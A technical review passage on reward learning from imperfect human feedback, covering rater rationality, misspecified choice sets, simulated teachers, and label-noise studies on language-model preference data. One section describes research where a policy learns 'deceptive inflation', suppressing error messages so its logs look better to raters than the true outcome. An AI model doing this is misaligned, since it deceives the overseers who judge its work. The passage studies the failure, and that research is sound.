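### Reward scale and the rationality coefficient

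In the formula for a comparison, k appears only as a multiplier of the reward gap. Doubling every reward and halving k leaves every probability unchanged, so a careful rater with mild preferences produces the same data as a careless rater with strong ones. We can't tell these raters apart from comparisons alone, however many we collect. Skalse and colleagues take k as given.

If k is the same for every judgment, a wrong value scales all gaps by the same factor, which does little harm. The ambiguity matters more when k varies. If raters check arithmetic carefully (k = 2) but skim essays (k = 0.5), a true gap of 1.0 becomes a learned gap of 2.0 in arithmetic and 0.5 in essays. Training then puts four times as much weight on an equal improvement in arithmetic.

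Developers can work out part of this from the data. If two raters judge the same pairs and one rater's log-odds are always twice the other's, her coefficient is twice as large. Developers can't compare the coefficients for arithmetic and essays this way, because no pair belongs to both. They would need other data, such as pairs with a known difference in quality.

A value of k that is too high makes a learner give too much weight to the rater's mistakes. Suppose the learner is deciding whether A or B is better by 1.0, and the rater clicks A by accident. That click multiplies the odds in favour of A by 2.7 if k = 1, and by 148 if k = 5. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found in simulations and a user study that overestimating people's rationality can badly damage the learned reward. It recommends fitting the coefficient to real data for each type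 of feedback instead of using a default value.

### When the formula for the rater is wrong

Raters may also depart from the formula itself. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how much a small departure can distort the reward learned from demonstrations with continuous actions, such as how hard to fire an engine. They proved that, for any set of such demonstrations, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the developer assumes, but for whom the squared error in the learned reward is more than half the largest possible.

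In the proof, this person is vastly more likely, under certain rewards, to take the exact actions that appear in the data. The range of affected actions is so narrow that her overall behaviour hardly changes, but it includes every action the developer sees.

Real people are unlikely to have such habits in exactly the places where the data fall. Hong and colleagues show that the damage is limited if the probabilities of actions respond smoothly to the reward, a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Then, on average over possible datasets,

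squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence between the real and the assumed behaviour

where c measures how strongly the condition holds and the divergence is an average over the situations the person meets. A better model of the person therefore lowers the limit on the error. The condition isn't guaranteed, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates it.

The limit can also be too loose to be useful. One of their formulas limits the divergence for a person who cares less about the future than the developer assumes. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.99 and a true one of 0.95, the limit is 640, which allows almost any behaviour. Their experiments are more reassuring. They collected demonstrations from 10 people playing a moon-landing game and moved the assumed model step by step towards the players' real behaviour. The error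 in the learned reward fell as they did so, and no small error in the model caused a large error in the reward.

A comparison has only two options, so a large effect can't be confined to a narrow range of actions. Small departures can still matter when preferences are nearly unanimous, as in the earlier example of two answers that both almost always beat a third.

Large departures from the assumed model of the rater are more dangerous. Chan and colleagues simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, while the learner assumed they made ordinary random errors. The learned reward could be worse than the learner's initial guess. In one case, a short-sighted person walked to a nearby reward because she didn't look far enough ahead to see a distant one, and the learner inferred that the distant reward could not be much better. Similarly, if raters read only the first paragraph of an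 answer, a reward model could learn that the rest doesn't matter.

The learner often did much better if it assumed the right kind of bias, even at the wrong strength. When it had the correct model, some biases made people's behaviour more informative than perfect rationality would have. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned three steps ahead behaved differently depending on how much they valued speed, which gave the learner about 1 of a possible 2 bits of information. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged similarly, which gave it less than 0.01 bits. But a developer needs a precise model of the bias to benefit from this extra information.

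### Options the rater did not have

Another weakness of demonstrations and corrections is that the developer has to guess which options the rater considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

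Freedman and colleagues simulated five ways a robot can be wrong about the options a person is choosing from. They measured regret, the reward the robot loses by learning from the wrong set of options.

| What the robot gets wrong | Average regret |
|---|---|
| The person had the best option, and the robot overlooks some of her other options | 0.04 |
| The person had the best option, and the robot adds options she lacked | −0.04 |
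| The person had the best option, and the robot does both | −0.001 |
| The person lacked the best option, and the robot only adds options | 0.228 |
| The person lacked the best option, and the robot adds some options and overlooks others | 2.059 |

The last type is so harmful because the person's choice can be the worst option the robot knows about. The robot then learns the opposite of what she wants. Such cases were rare in the simulations. The median regret was zero for every type, but a few cases with high regret, up to 24.7, raised the average. Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming too many options, since this makes the worst type less likely.

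The same problem could arise when raters write answers for a chatbot. A rater who has five minutes and can't program will write a short answer without code. If the developer assumes she could have written anything, the reward model learns that people prefer short answers without code. Comparisons mostly avoid this problem because both options are on the screen.

### Raters who see only part of the behaviour

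Comparisons don't give this protection when the rater can't see everything the AI system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who see only a log of the system's work and judge it by what they believe happened. The reward model then learns how good each log looks to them.

One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose a visible failure is worth −3, a hidden failure −4 because it is harder to repair, and no attempt 0. When the log is empty, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried. She therefore values the empty log at −0.4, well above the −3 for a visible error, and the policy learns to hide its errors. With these numbers, the policy stops learning to hide errors only if the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure above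 75% when she sees an empty log.

Raters who are too suspicious also do harm. In another example, a successful installation normally produces no message. If raters doubt that a missing message means success, the assistant learns to produce long logs that they would rather not read.

Lang and colleagues call the first behaviour deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that if a given behaviour always produces the same log, a policy that maximises the learned reward but not the true one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly optimal policy that the learned reward ranks lower. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, so extra labels don't prevent this.

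A developer who knows what raters believe can build those beliefs into the learning formula. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases and got the best policy in three, one of them by luck. The fourth failed because a successful installation looks the same to raters whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. Their comparisons therefore determine only the average value of the two outcomes, and a reward that strongly favours suppression can fit the comparisons perfectly. Where no such ambiguity remains, small mistakes about the raters' beliefs cause only small errors in the learned reward.

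### Whether richer feedback must be better

The best argument for richer feedback is that developers can always discard the extra detail. If a rater grades two answers, the developer can work out which one the rater prefers, unless the grades are equal. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that anything computed from a set of data leaves at least as many possible rewards open as the data do.

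But this assumes that the rater judges just as well in the richer format. If she grades two answers in a hurry, the one she grades higher may not be the one she would pick with the answers side by side. It also assumes that the developer interprets the extra detail correctly, which is a larger assumption for richer formats. The developer has to choose a rule that links grades to rewards when using ratings, and guess what else the rater could have written when using demonstrations. If the rater can't see an error, a five-point grade only records more precisely how good the log looks to her.

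Demonstrations can end up less informative than comparisons even when people make no mistakes, because an optimal demonstration shows what is best but not how the alternatives rank. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues with error-free feedback, demonstrations narrowed down the reward faster at first but then levelled off, and comparisons eventually narrowed it further. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* reports that comparisons can also be more informative when people act very suboptimally, even if the rationality coefficient is the same for both formats.

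A developer can use both kinds of feedback. Skalse and colleagues prove that two kinds together rule out more reward functions than either does alone, provided that each rules out some that the other doesn't. Jeon and colleagues combine them by multiplying the probabilities of all the choices, with a separate rationality coefficient for each type of feedback. If the coefficient for demonstrations is too high, the learner will give them more weight than comparisons even where the comparisons are more reliable.

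## Simulated teachers in robot and game tasks

A simulated teacher is a program that answers in place of a human rater. Simulated robots and video games usually come with a score for good behaviour, such as how well a robot walks, and experimenters treat this score as the gold reward. The teacher looks at two short clips of behaviour, adds up the gold reward in each and picks the clip with the higher total. The reward model learns from these answers without access to the gold reward. The experimenters then train a policy on the reward model's scores and measure how much gold reward the policy earns.

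A simulated teacher makes no errors unless the experimenters add them. The experimenters can add one fault, keep everything else the same, and measure how much worse the policy gets. If performance drops by more than the usual variation between runs, the fault caused the drop. Researchers who flip labels in text data have a less certain baseline, because they usually start from human choices that already contain an unknown number of errors.

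If a simulated teacher that gives wrong answers at random 10% of the time ruins a policy, human raters who make the same mistakes probably would too. But only studies of people can show how often raters make mistakes, and on which questions.

### A fixed error rate

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, trained policies for simulated robots and Atari games on comparisons of short clips. They allowed for a fixed 10% rate of human error, but later papers differ on how. According to *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, the 2017 simulated teacher switched the winner and the loser in 10% of comparisons. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, instead describe an error-free teacher and a reward model trained to give the recorded winner a 95% probability rather than 100%. That target fits a rater who answers at random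 10% of the time, because half of the random answers are right by chance.

Switching labels damages the data, while a 95% target only makes the learned model less confident, because training no longer pushes any gap in reward above 2.9. Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, both methods assume that raters err equally often on easy and hard questions.

### The five faults in B-Pref

B-Pref is a benchmark, a shared set of tests for comparing training methods. It would have been very slow to run with human raters. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of human work. Lee and colleagues trained policies for four tasks using two training methods and six teachers, with ten runs of each combination. At the same labeling rate, 1,000 comparisons for each of those 480 runs would take about 480 hours.

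One of the six teachers is error-free, and each of the others has a single fault:

| Fault | How the teacher answers | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chance errors | Follows the Bradley-Terry model, so it errs mostly on close pairs | Rationality coefficient of 1 |
| Plain mistakes | Finds the better clip, then sometimes reports the other one | 10% of answers |
| Short-sightedness | Gives each step less weight than the step after it | 0.9 times the weight |
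| Skipped questions | Gives no answer when both clips score below a threshold | A tenth of what the current policy earns, on average, in a clip of that length |
| Ties | Calls two clips equal when their scores differ by less than a threshold | The same threshold |

Two tasks involved walking, one on two legs and one on four, and two involved a robot arm. For the walking tasks, Lee and colleagues divided each policy's result by the result of the same training with the gold reward. Both training methods did fairly well with the error-free teacher and the teachers that skipped questions or declared ties, but often did badly with the teachers that made plain mistakes or chance errors. In their discussion, Lee and colleagues don't place the short-sighted teacher in either group.

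On the four-legged robot, skips and ties led to better policies than error-free answers did. A plausible reason is that the error-free teacher picks a winner even when two clips are almost equal, and gives the same answer when they differ greatly. A tie pulls the gap between the clips' learned rewards towards zero. If so, the tie option helped by letting the teacher express more, since the error-free teacher had no noise to remove.

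The results suggest that wrong answers do more harm than missing or undecided ones. They can't show whether chance errors are worse than plain mistakes, because Lee and colleagues didn't match the error rates. The teacher with plain mistakes flips 10% of its answers on average. The error rate of the teacher with chance errors depends on which clips it sees, and is 27% when their totals differ by 1 and less than 1% when they differ by 5.

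Short-sightedness is the only one of the five faults that acts as a bias. In a 50-step clip, the short-sighted teacher gives the last ten steps 65% of the weight and the first 25 steps only 7%. It answers the same question the same way every time, even when it picks the worse clip. The teacher with 10% plain mistakes would match its own earlier answers only 82% of the time. Asking every question twice would therefore expose the plain mistakes but not the short-sightedness.

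Lee and colleagues also tried using the 95% target to correct for plain mistakes, on the two-legged robot with 500 comparisons, but it barely helped. Choosing better questions was more useful. On the four-legged robot, asking about the pairs on which the reward model was least certain gave better policies than asking about random pairs, even with the teacher that declares ties, which called more of the uncertain pairs equal.

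These tests used the leading methods of 2021. They show that those methods were fragile, and newer ones may cope better with wrong answers.

### Robot users who disagree and make mistakes

Later robot studies simulate the same faults. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites Cheng and colleagues (2024) and Heo and colleagues (2025) as earlier examples. In the 2026 study, the simulated users also want different things.

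Kim and colleagues simulated 30 users in each of four environments with moving robots. Each user scored clips on three qualities, such as energy efficiency, posture and regularity of gait, and had its own weights for them. The user labeled a clip good if its weighted score was above 0.5 and bad otherwise. Each user labeled only 50 or 100 clips. To add errors, the researchers picked one of B-Pref's five faults at random for each label. A milder setting changed 16% of the labels and a stronger one 28%.

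Because the experimenters know each user's weights, they can tell differences in taste from labeling errors, which is rarely possible with human data. Kim and colleagues sorted the users into groups with similar tastes and trained a reward model and a policy for each group. With clean labels, three or five groups gave better results than one reward model for everybody. They also gave better results than a separate model for each user, probably because 50 or 100 labels are too few to train one. This held for both average satisfaction and that of the least satisfied 30% of users, and the advantage largely persisted at both noise levels.

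Grouping may not explain all of the gain, because the group models also build on a component that first learns from everyone's clips without labels. When that component was removed, average satisfaction on the task with a one-legged hopping robot fell from 0.77 to 0.64.

The chance errors in this study are also much harsher than in B-Pref, even at the same rationality coefficient of 1. B-Pref adds up the reward over a whole clip, so two clips can differ by many points. Here the scores run from 0 to 1 and the cut-off is 0.5, so even a clip with a perfect score is labeled "good" only 62% of the time. One label in five is subject to these errors, and between 38% and 50% of those labels are wrong. Near-random answers therefore account for about 8 to 10 of the 16 percentage points of changed labels. The study shows that grouping can still work with a mixture of faults, but it doesn't show how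 much harm each fault did.

### Six kinds of feedback under comparable noise

B-Pref's teachers only compare clips. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* extends the method to six kinds of feedback in ten environments. Six of the environments involve simulated bodies, including a cheetah, an ant and a humanoid. One is a robot-arm task, and the other three are driving tasks.

The researchers generated five datasets for each environment. Each holds 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps or, for the two descriptive kinds of feedback, 10,000 groups of similar moments. The clips come from different stages of a policy's training, so the behavior they show ranges from clumsy to skilled.

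| Feedback | How the program produces it | What the noise does |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Grades a clip from 1 to 10 by its total reward | Moves the grade |
| Comparison | Picks the clip with the higher total, leaving out near-ties | Flips the answer when it reverses the order |
| Demonstration | Records a well-trained expert policy at work | Shifts the recorded positions and actions |
| Correction | Lets the expert redo a clip from the same starting point | Flips the answer when it reverses the order |
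| Description | Gives the average reward for a group of similar moments | Moves the score |
| Descriptive preference | Picks the group with the higher average reward | Flips the answer when it reverses the order |

The kind of feedback mattered even when the feedback had no errors. With some kinds, policies matched the expert in three environments, but in other environments, such as the ant and a swimming robot, policies did much worse than with the gold reward. The two descriptive kinds generally did best, although demonstrations did better for the swimmer.

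To make the noise comparable across kinds of feedback, the researchers added random amounts to the underlying gold reward, then derived the ratings, comparisons and descriptions from the result. The amounts follow a Gaussian distribution cut off at the ends of the scale.

A noise level of 0.5 corresponds roughly to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one eighth of the reward range. If the noise is independent for each clip, two clips that differ by 5% of the range are ranked in the wrong order about 39% of the time, and two that differ by half the range about 0.2% of the time. The noise is therefore mild in one respect, because the errors fall mostly on close calls, where they should in theory do the least harm.

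The paper assumes that human errors follow a Gaussian distribution rather than measuring them, and acknowledges that this may understate errors from misclicks and misunderstandings. It also provides little evidence about shared bias, because the noise has no preferred direction except near the ends of the scale.

The researchers report the effects of noise for the six simulated bodies, with three runs per setting. As noise increased, reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the gold reward than those trained on descriptions. Models trained on demonstrations started with a low correlation and changed less. Policies trained on descriptions were also the least affected by noise, which had a strong effect on them only in the swimmer environment.

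Part of this advantage may come from the detail in a description. A description gives a score for one kind of moment, while a rating gives a single number for up to 50 steps, so the learner has to work out which steps earned it. A program can easily produce the scores for descriptions, but a person would have to grade thousands of combinations of joint positions and forces. According to the paper, this feedback would be hard to collect.

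Descriptions also seem to need more data. When the researchers reduced the number of answers, comparisons did relatively well, while ratings and descriptions got noticeably worse. This test may have put ratings and descriptions at a disadvantage, though, because the researchers removed answers without recalculating the grading scale or the groups.

#### Better correlation without better policies

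Learned rewards that correlated more strongly with the gold reward didn't reliably produce better policies. For the ant, the correlation was high, but the policy didn't match the expert's performance. For the humanoid, policies performed nearly as well as the expert even though the correlation was lower, especially with demonstrations.

One likely reason is that the researchers measured correlation on existing clips, while a policy behaves in new ways as it trains. Demonstrations may also teach the reward model something useful that correlation misses. The researchers trained the model to score expert behaviour above random behaviour, and a model that does this can guide a policy well even if it ranks mediocre clips incorrectly. A study that measures only correlation could therefore misjudge which faults in feedback matter to the final policy.

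Moderate noise even improved some policies, particularly with corrections. The paper suggests that the noise softens the labels on close pairs, so the reward model learns mostly from pairs with a clear difference. But softened labels barely helped in B-Pref, and some of the gains could be due to chance because each setting had only three runs.

#### Unusually good experts

The demonstrations and corrections came from better sources than most developers could get. The researchers trained five experts for each environment and kept the best four. From each starting point, they used the expert that did best and dropped its attempt if it failed to beat the original clip. A person who had to steer a humanoid joint by joint would do far worse, so the results for demonstrations and corrections are probably too optimistic.

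The researchers also tried combining all six kinds of feedback by averaging the reward models' scores. This matched the best single kind for the cheetah, but did no better than the average of the single kinds for a two-legged walker. Early tests suggested that combining a few selected kinds works better than combining all six, and leaving out corrections helped.

### Estimating the reliability of each kind of feedback

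Jeon and colleagues' scheme allows separate rationality coefficients for different kinds of feedback. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (2022), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues tested whether estimating these coefficients separately improves the learned rewards.

The main simulations use a grid of coloured squares, where the colours determine the reward. The simulated person first gives five answers for each of four known rewards, and the learner uses these to estimate the coefficient. The learner then tries to infer an unknown reward from five more answers. When the person made many errors, the estimated coefficient gave much better results than the default of 1, and did about as well as the true value.

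Guessing the coefficient too low did less harm than guessing it too high. If a person always picks the best option, the true reward fits her answers at least as well as any other reward, whatever coefficient the learner assumes. A low guess only makes the learner less confident than it could be, while a high guess gives too much weight to any mistakes, such as the accidental click described earlier.

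An estimated coefficient also helped with some biases, even though it describes only how often people err, not in which direction. Ghosal and colleagues found that it improved learning from demonstrations by short-sighted people and by people who pay attention only to the most intense moments. It didn't help with people who overrate the chance of a good outcome. For them, the best coefficient changed from one reward to another, so an estimate from the known rewards didn't fit the unknown one. A learner with an exact model of the bias often did much better than one with only an estimated coefficient.

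A close fit to the person's behaviour didn't guarantee the right reward. When the person was extremely short-sighted, the formula could reproduce her behaviour almost perfectly with many different rewards, so the learner couldn't tell which one was hers.

The coefficient a learner assumes also affects which questions it asks. In one simulation, comparisons were very reliable (a coefficient of 10) and demonstrations very unreliable (0.1). A learner that assumed a coefficient of 1 for both kinds of feedback underrated the comparisons and chose its questions badly. In another simulation, the assumed coefficients were too high for every kind of feedback, and misreading the answers did more harm than choosing the wrong questions.

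Ghosal and colleagues then repeated the test with seven people, aged 21 to 58. Each person gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five rewards, or 350 answers in total. The controls for demonstrations were slippery, so people often couldn't do what they intended. The learner estimated the coefficients from four of the rewards and tried to infer the fifth.

Separate coefficients improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the learner could choose between the two kinds of feedback.

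The study had seven participants, enough to show that the method can work outside a simulation but too few to establish how reliable demonstrations or comparisons usually are. The experimenters deliberately made the demonstrations difficult and told participants which reward to pursue. Assigning the reward let them check every answer, but it also removed the hardest part of many real rating tasks. It is easier for a rater to pretend to value red squares over blue ones than to adopt someone else's idea of a good condolence letter.

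## Planted errors in language-model preference data

Researchers plant errors in language-model preference data in two main ways. Some take existing comparisons and swap the winner and loser in a random share of them. Others train a large reward model, treat its scores as the gold reward, and use them to simulate a teacher's answers. This second method lets them control the error rate exactly, but the gold reward is itself only a learned estimate.

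### Flipping 30% of the labels

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four public datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena votes, and PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. They trained reward models from four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The table gives the share of peak held-out accuracy that each reward model kept with 30% of the labels flipped.

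| Language model | Parameters | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | Chatbot Arena | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 350 million | 89% | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| TinyLlama | 1 billion | 90% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 79% | 93% | 95% | 85% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 7 billion | 93% | 94% | 92% | 91% |

Shen and colleagues call all four datasets "extremely noise invariant", but they report accuracy as a share of its peak, which makes the drops in accuracy look small. If the peak were 70%, a reward model that guessed, with 50% accuracy, would still keep 71% of it. Errors in the held-out labels hide more of the drop. If a quarter of those labels are wrong, a model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly appears to have an accuracy of 70%. A model that kept 95% of that peak would rank 83% of pairs correctly, and one that kept 79% would rank about 60% correctly.

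The flips also moved the reward models' predictions toward 50%, as expected from the theory of random flips. Predictions moved fastest on HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and Shen and colleagues suspect that HH-RLHF's labels were noisier to begin with.

The flips reduced calibration error, which is the average difference between the predicted probability and how often the prediction comes true. For a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, it fell from 0.183 with no flips to 0.086 with 30% of labels flipped, probably because the original model was overconfident. Suppose a model gives its favoured answers a 90% chance but is right only 72% of the time, an error of 18 points. If flips lower its confidence to 66% and its accuracy to 70%, the error drops to 4 points, although the model has become worse at choosing. Shen and colleagues note that a model can reach zero calibration error by always predicting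 the average label, which here means giving every answer a 50% chance. A low calibration error is therefore weak evidence of label quality unless accuracy also stays high.

### Flipped labels compared with fewer labels

By the earlier rule, flipping 30% of labels should do about as much harm as discarding 84% of them, because 1/(1 − 0.6)² is 6.25. Shen and colleagues also trained on fractions of each dataset, which allows a rough check. On HH-RLHF, models reached more than 95% of their full-data accuracy with 10% to 25% of the data, depending on the model. Keeping 16% of the labels should therefore have lowered accuracy only slightly, yet flipping 30% lowered it by 7% to 21%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, models needed at least half the data to exceed 95%, so losses of 6% to 15% from the flips are less surprising.

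The rule may fail on HH-RLHF because it assumes that the learner averages out errors. A large model can instead memorise individual wrong labels, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 did lose the most. Its chat version lost the least on this dataset, perhaps because its developers had already trained it on part of HH-RLHF.

More labels brought modest gains. PKU-SafeRLHF benefited most, with accuracy rising by 2.4% to 4.7% on average each time the dataset doubled. Larger models gained less on every dataset. On RewardBench, a public test of reward models on chat, reasoning and safety, extra data often left scores unchanged and sometimes lowered them. PKU-SafeRLHF gave the best safety scores at every size, and 10,000 of its examples outperformed 140,000 from HH-RLHF, so relevance to the task mattered more than dataset size in this comparison.

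Shen and colleagues also tested whether reward models learn more from pairs of clearly different answers. They measured the similarity of the answers in each pair with a program that turns text into lists of numbers, then trained only on pairs below a similarity threshold. Compared with random samples of the same size, these pairs often helped the 350-million-parameter model but made little difference to models with a billion parameters or more. If errors on hard-to-distinguish pairs were causing most of the harm, removing such pairs should have helped the larger models too. But the test is indirect, because two answers can share most of their words and still differ in an important fact.

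### Planted flips on top of existing errors

When experimenters flip 30% of the labels in a preference dataset at random, more than 30% end up wrong, because the original labels already contain errors. If a quarter of the labels were wrong to begin with, 17.5% of all labels stay wrong because they aren't flipped (0.25 × 0.70), and another 22.5% become wrong because they are (0.75 × 0.30), for a total error rate of 40%. The experimenters also accidentally correct 7.5% of the labels by flipping ones that were already wrong (0.25 × 0.30).

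With e for the existing flip rate and f for the planted one:

total flip rate = e + f − 2ef

| Planted flips | Total if 10% of labels were already wrong | Total if 25% were already wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 25% |
| 10% | 18% | 30% |
| 20% | 26% | 35% |
| 30% | 34% | 40% |
| 40% | 42% | 45% |

The formula assumes that the planted flips are independent of the existing errors, which holds if the experimenters choose the flips at random. A quarter is a plausible error rate for public datasets, but the true rate depends on how much of the disagreement between raters is error.

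Therefore, when a quarter of the labels are already wrong, flipping 10% of all labels at random raises the true error rate by only five percentage points. Readers who mistake the planted flip rate for the true error rate on a graph of accuracy will underestimate how much errors reduce accuracy. The graph also starts at a true error rate of 25%, while a developer would like to know what would happen if that rate fell to 10%. Planting more errors can't measure this directly, so the developer would have to extrapolate from results at 25% and above.

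### Training a policy on flawed labels

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, avoided this problem by generating all the labels themselves. For each of two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant, they trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model and used its scores as the gold reward. A 770-million-parameter policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, which the researchers grouped into four pairs. A simulated teacher then picked a winner in each pair, with one of three kinds of noise:

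- Random noise flips the correct answer with a fixed probability.
- Stochastic noise follows the Bradley-Terry model, with a setting that makes the teacher more or less reliable.
- Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each answer's gold reward before the teacher compares them.

Gao and colleagues trained the policy on these comparisons with DPO, which skips the separate reward model. They measured how often the trained policy's answer scored higher under the gold reward than the original policy's, and repeated each setting 5 to 10 times.

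Another ten points of noise lowered this win rate by less than ten points when the flip rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Even at a flip rate of 45%, the trained policy won more than half the time, and only completely random labels made it worse than the original.

Losses should accelerate in this way. Without noise, the teacher always picks the better answer, so flipping its labels at random at rate e leaves a Bradley-Terry gap of ln((1 − e)/e) between winner and loser. The gap is 2.20 at a flip rate of 10%, 0.85 at 30% and 0.41 at 40%, and it halves to 0.20 at 45%.

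The kind of noise made no significant difference to the win rate at a given flip rate. This is surprising, because errors concentrated on close pairs should do less harm than errors spread evenly. In the summarizing task, the teacher with 30% stochastic noise was wrong on 36% of pairs whose gold rewards differed by 1, but only 9% of pairs whose gold rewards differed by 4. Random noise gave a 30% error rate in both cases. The win rate may be too coarse to show the difference, since it counts a narrow win the same as a wide one. Very large differences in quality may also have been rare, because the policy generated both answers in each pair.

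Gao and colleagues conclude that the rate of noise matters rather than its type, but this conclusion applies only to errors that vary at random from pair to pair. None of the three teachers consistently overrated long answers, for example, or answers containing a particular persuasive mistake.

They also tried to reduce the damage. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original policy didn't help, and in some cases it made the policy worse. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a model during training to discourage memorisation, did significant harm at higher rates. These results fit better with wrong labels weakening the training signal than with the policy memorising them. Both measures should have helped against memorisation, but a stronger penalty further limits what the policy can learn from a weak signal. Filtering the data by confidence helped significantly, but only for certain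 types of noise.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Shen and colleagues describe preference data as extremely robust to noise, while Gao and colleagues find performance "highly sensitive" to it. Most of the contradiction disappears when noise in both studies is measured as the total share of wrong labels. If a quarter of the original labels were already wrong, Shen and colleagues' experiment with 30% planted flips had about 40% wrong labels in total. The steepest losses in Gao and colleagues' study begin at about that rate, and both studies found moderate losses below it.

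The remaining difference probably comes from what they measured. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, but policy training also depends on the size of the gap between the scores, which randomly flipped labels shrink. If the penalty on the policy stays the same, these flips can therefore make its incentive to favor the better answer much weaker while reducing the reward model's accuracy only a little.

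The studies also differ in their models, data and training methods, so this explanation remains untested. Shen and colleagues did not train policies on their flipped labels, and Gao and colleagues did not train separate reward models on theirs. Neither study shows how much a developer would gain by cleaning real data. Gao and colleagues' curve implies that cutting errors from 25% to zero would raise the win rate by less than 25 points, but they measured it on small policies judged by an artificial standard.

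### Gold rewards learned from noisy labels

That standard is somewhat suspect because Gao and colleagues trained each gold reward on the public preference pairs for its task, and those pairs already contain the kind of errors whose effects the experiment is meant to measure. They list studies in which reward models had noise rates of 21% to 27% on the summarizing task. A gold reward with a similar noise rate would disagree with the reference judgments on roughly one pair in four before anyone planted an error.

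The experiment can still show how random errors affect learning, because the researchers know exactly how often the teacher departs from the gold reward. But it can't show how bias affects learning, because the researchers would count the original raters' bias as part of the truth. If those raters favoured long summaries, the gold reward probably does too, and a policy that writes needlessly long summaries will then score higher.

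A learned gold reward may also make the task too easy. The gold reward and the policy both come from the T5 family of language models. The smaller model may imitate the larger one's preferences more easily than those of people, who notice things that neither model represents. In that case, the policies would withstand noise better in the experiment than with human raters.

Using existing labels as the truth doesn't avoid the difficulty, because those labels contain the raters' shared mistakes too. UltraFeedback's scores come from GPT-4, so a reward model that does well on them has learned to match another AI system's ratings.

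### Planting a bias

*ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines a few trusted human labels with many labels from a flawed teacher. Some of its experiments test the missing kind of error, using teachers whose mistakes lean in one direction. The simplest is a toy task in which the reward is a weighted sum of 20 features. The learner received 50 pairs with unbiased labels and 5,000 pairs labeled by a teacher whose weights were shifted in a fixed direction, by an amount ranging from 0 to 1.

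Even the largest shift turned the teacher's weights only about 13 degrees away from the true ones, which makes the teacher wrong on roughly 7% of pairs. If 7% of labels were instead flipped at random, the learner could still approach 100% accuracy, but with the shifted teacher it would stop at about 93% however many labels it received.

Many mildly biased labels can be more useful than a few unbiased ones. For shifts of up to 0.4, the paper's method did nearly as well as training on the teacher's 5,000 labels alone, and better than training on the 50 unbiased labels alone. With only 50 unbiased labels, chance errors in the learned weights did more harm than the teacher's bias.

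Frankel and colleagues derive how much of the bias a learner should correct at each training step, assuming a practically unlimited supply of teacher labels:

share of bias to correct = B² / (B² + S/n)

Here B is the size of the teacher's bias in that step, n is the number of trusted labels used in it, and S measures the random variation that each trusted label adds. If B² equals S/n, the learner should correct half the bias. With ten times as many trusted labels, it should correct 91%. A developer with very few trusted labels is better off accepting most of the bias, because correcting it would add too much noise.

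#### Biased teachers on real comparisons

The researchers then applied their method to a reward model based on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using a public set of 80,000 comparisons. They trained only the final layer, which turns the model's internal representation of an answer into a score. In one set of tests, they flipped 5%, 10% or 20% of the teacher's labels at random. With human labels for 1% of the pairs and a 20% flip rate for the rest, their method reached 0.77 accuracy, compared with 0.64 for the human labels alone. The large supply of teacher labels was therefore useful despite the 20% random errors.

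Another set of tests used existing models as teachers instead of flipping labels, and 5% of the pairs had human labels. Frankel and colleagues report that the Llama teacher's disagreements with people were concentrated in certain styles of answer, such as wordy or heavily formatted ones.

| Teacher | Agreement with human labels | Accuracy, human labels only | Accuracy, all labels pooled | Accuracy, ABC-Align |
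|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama reward model, 1 billion parameters | 82% | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Qwen reward model, 0.5 billion | 74% | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| GPT-2 reward model | 66% | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Model with a random final layer | 50% | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

The GPT-2 teacher's labels can be used to roughly separate bias from noise. The teacher disagreed with the human labels 34% of the time, and adding its roughly 74,000 labels to the 3,900 human ones lowered accuracy from 0.66 to 0.64. Random errors at the same rate should have raised accuracy. By the 1/(1 − 2e)² rule, the pooled labels would have been as useful as about 10,000 correct ones. Accuracy had risen from 0.64 to 0.66 when the human labels increased from about 780 to 3,900, so 10,000 correct labels should have given about 0.67. The actual accuracy was about three points lower, probably because some of the teacher's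 errors didn't cancel.

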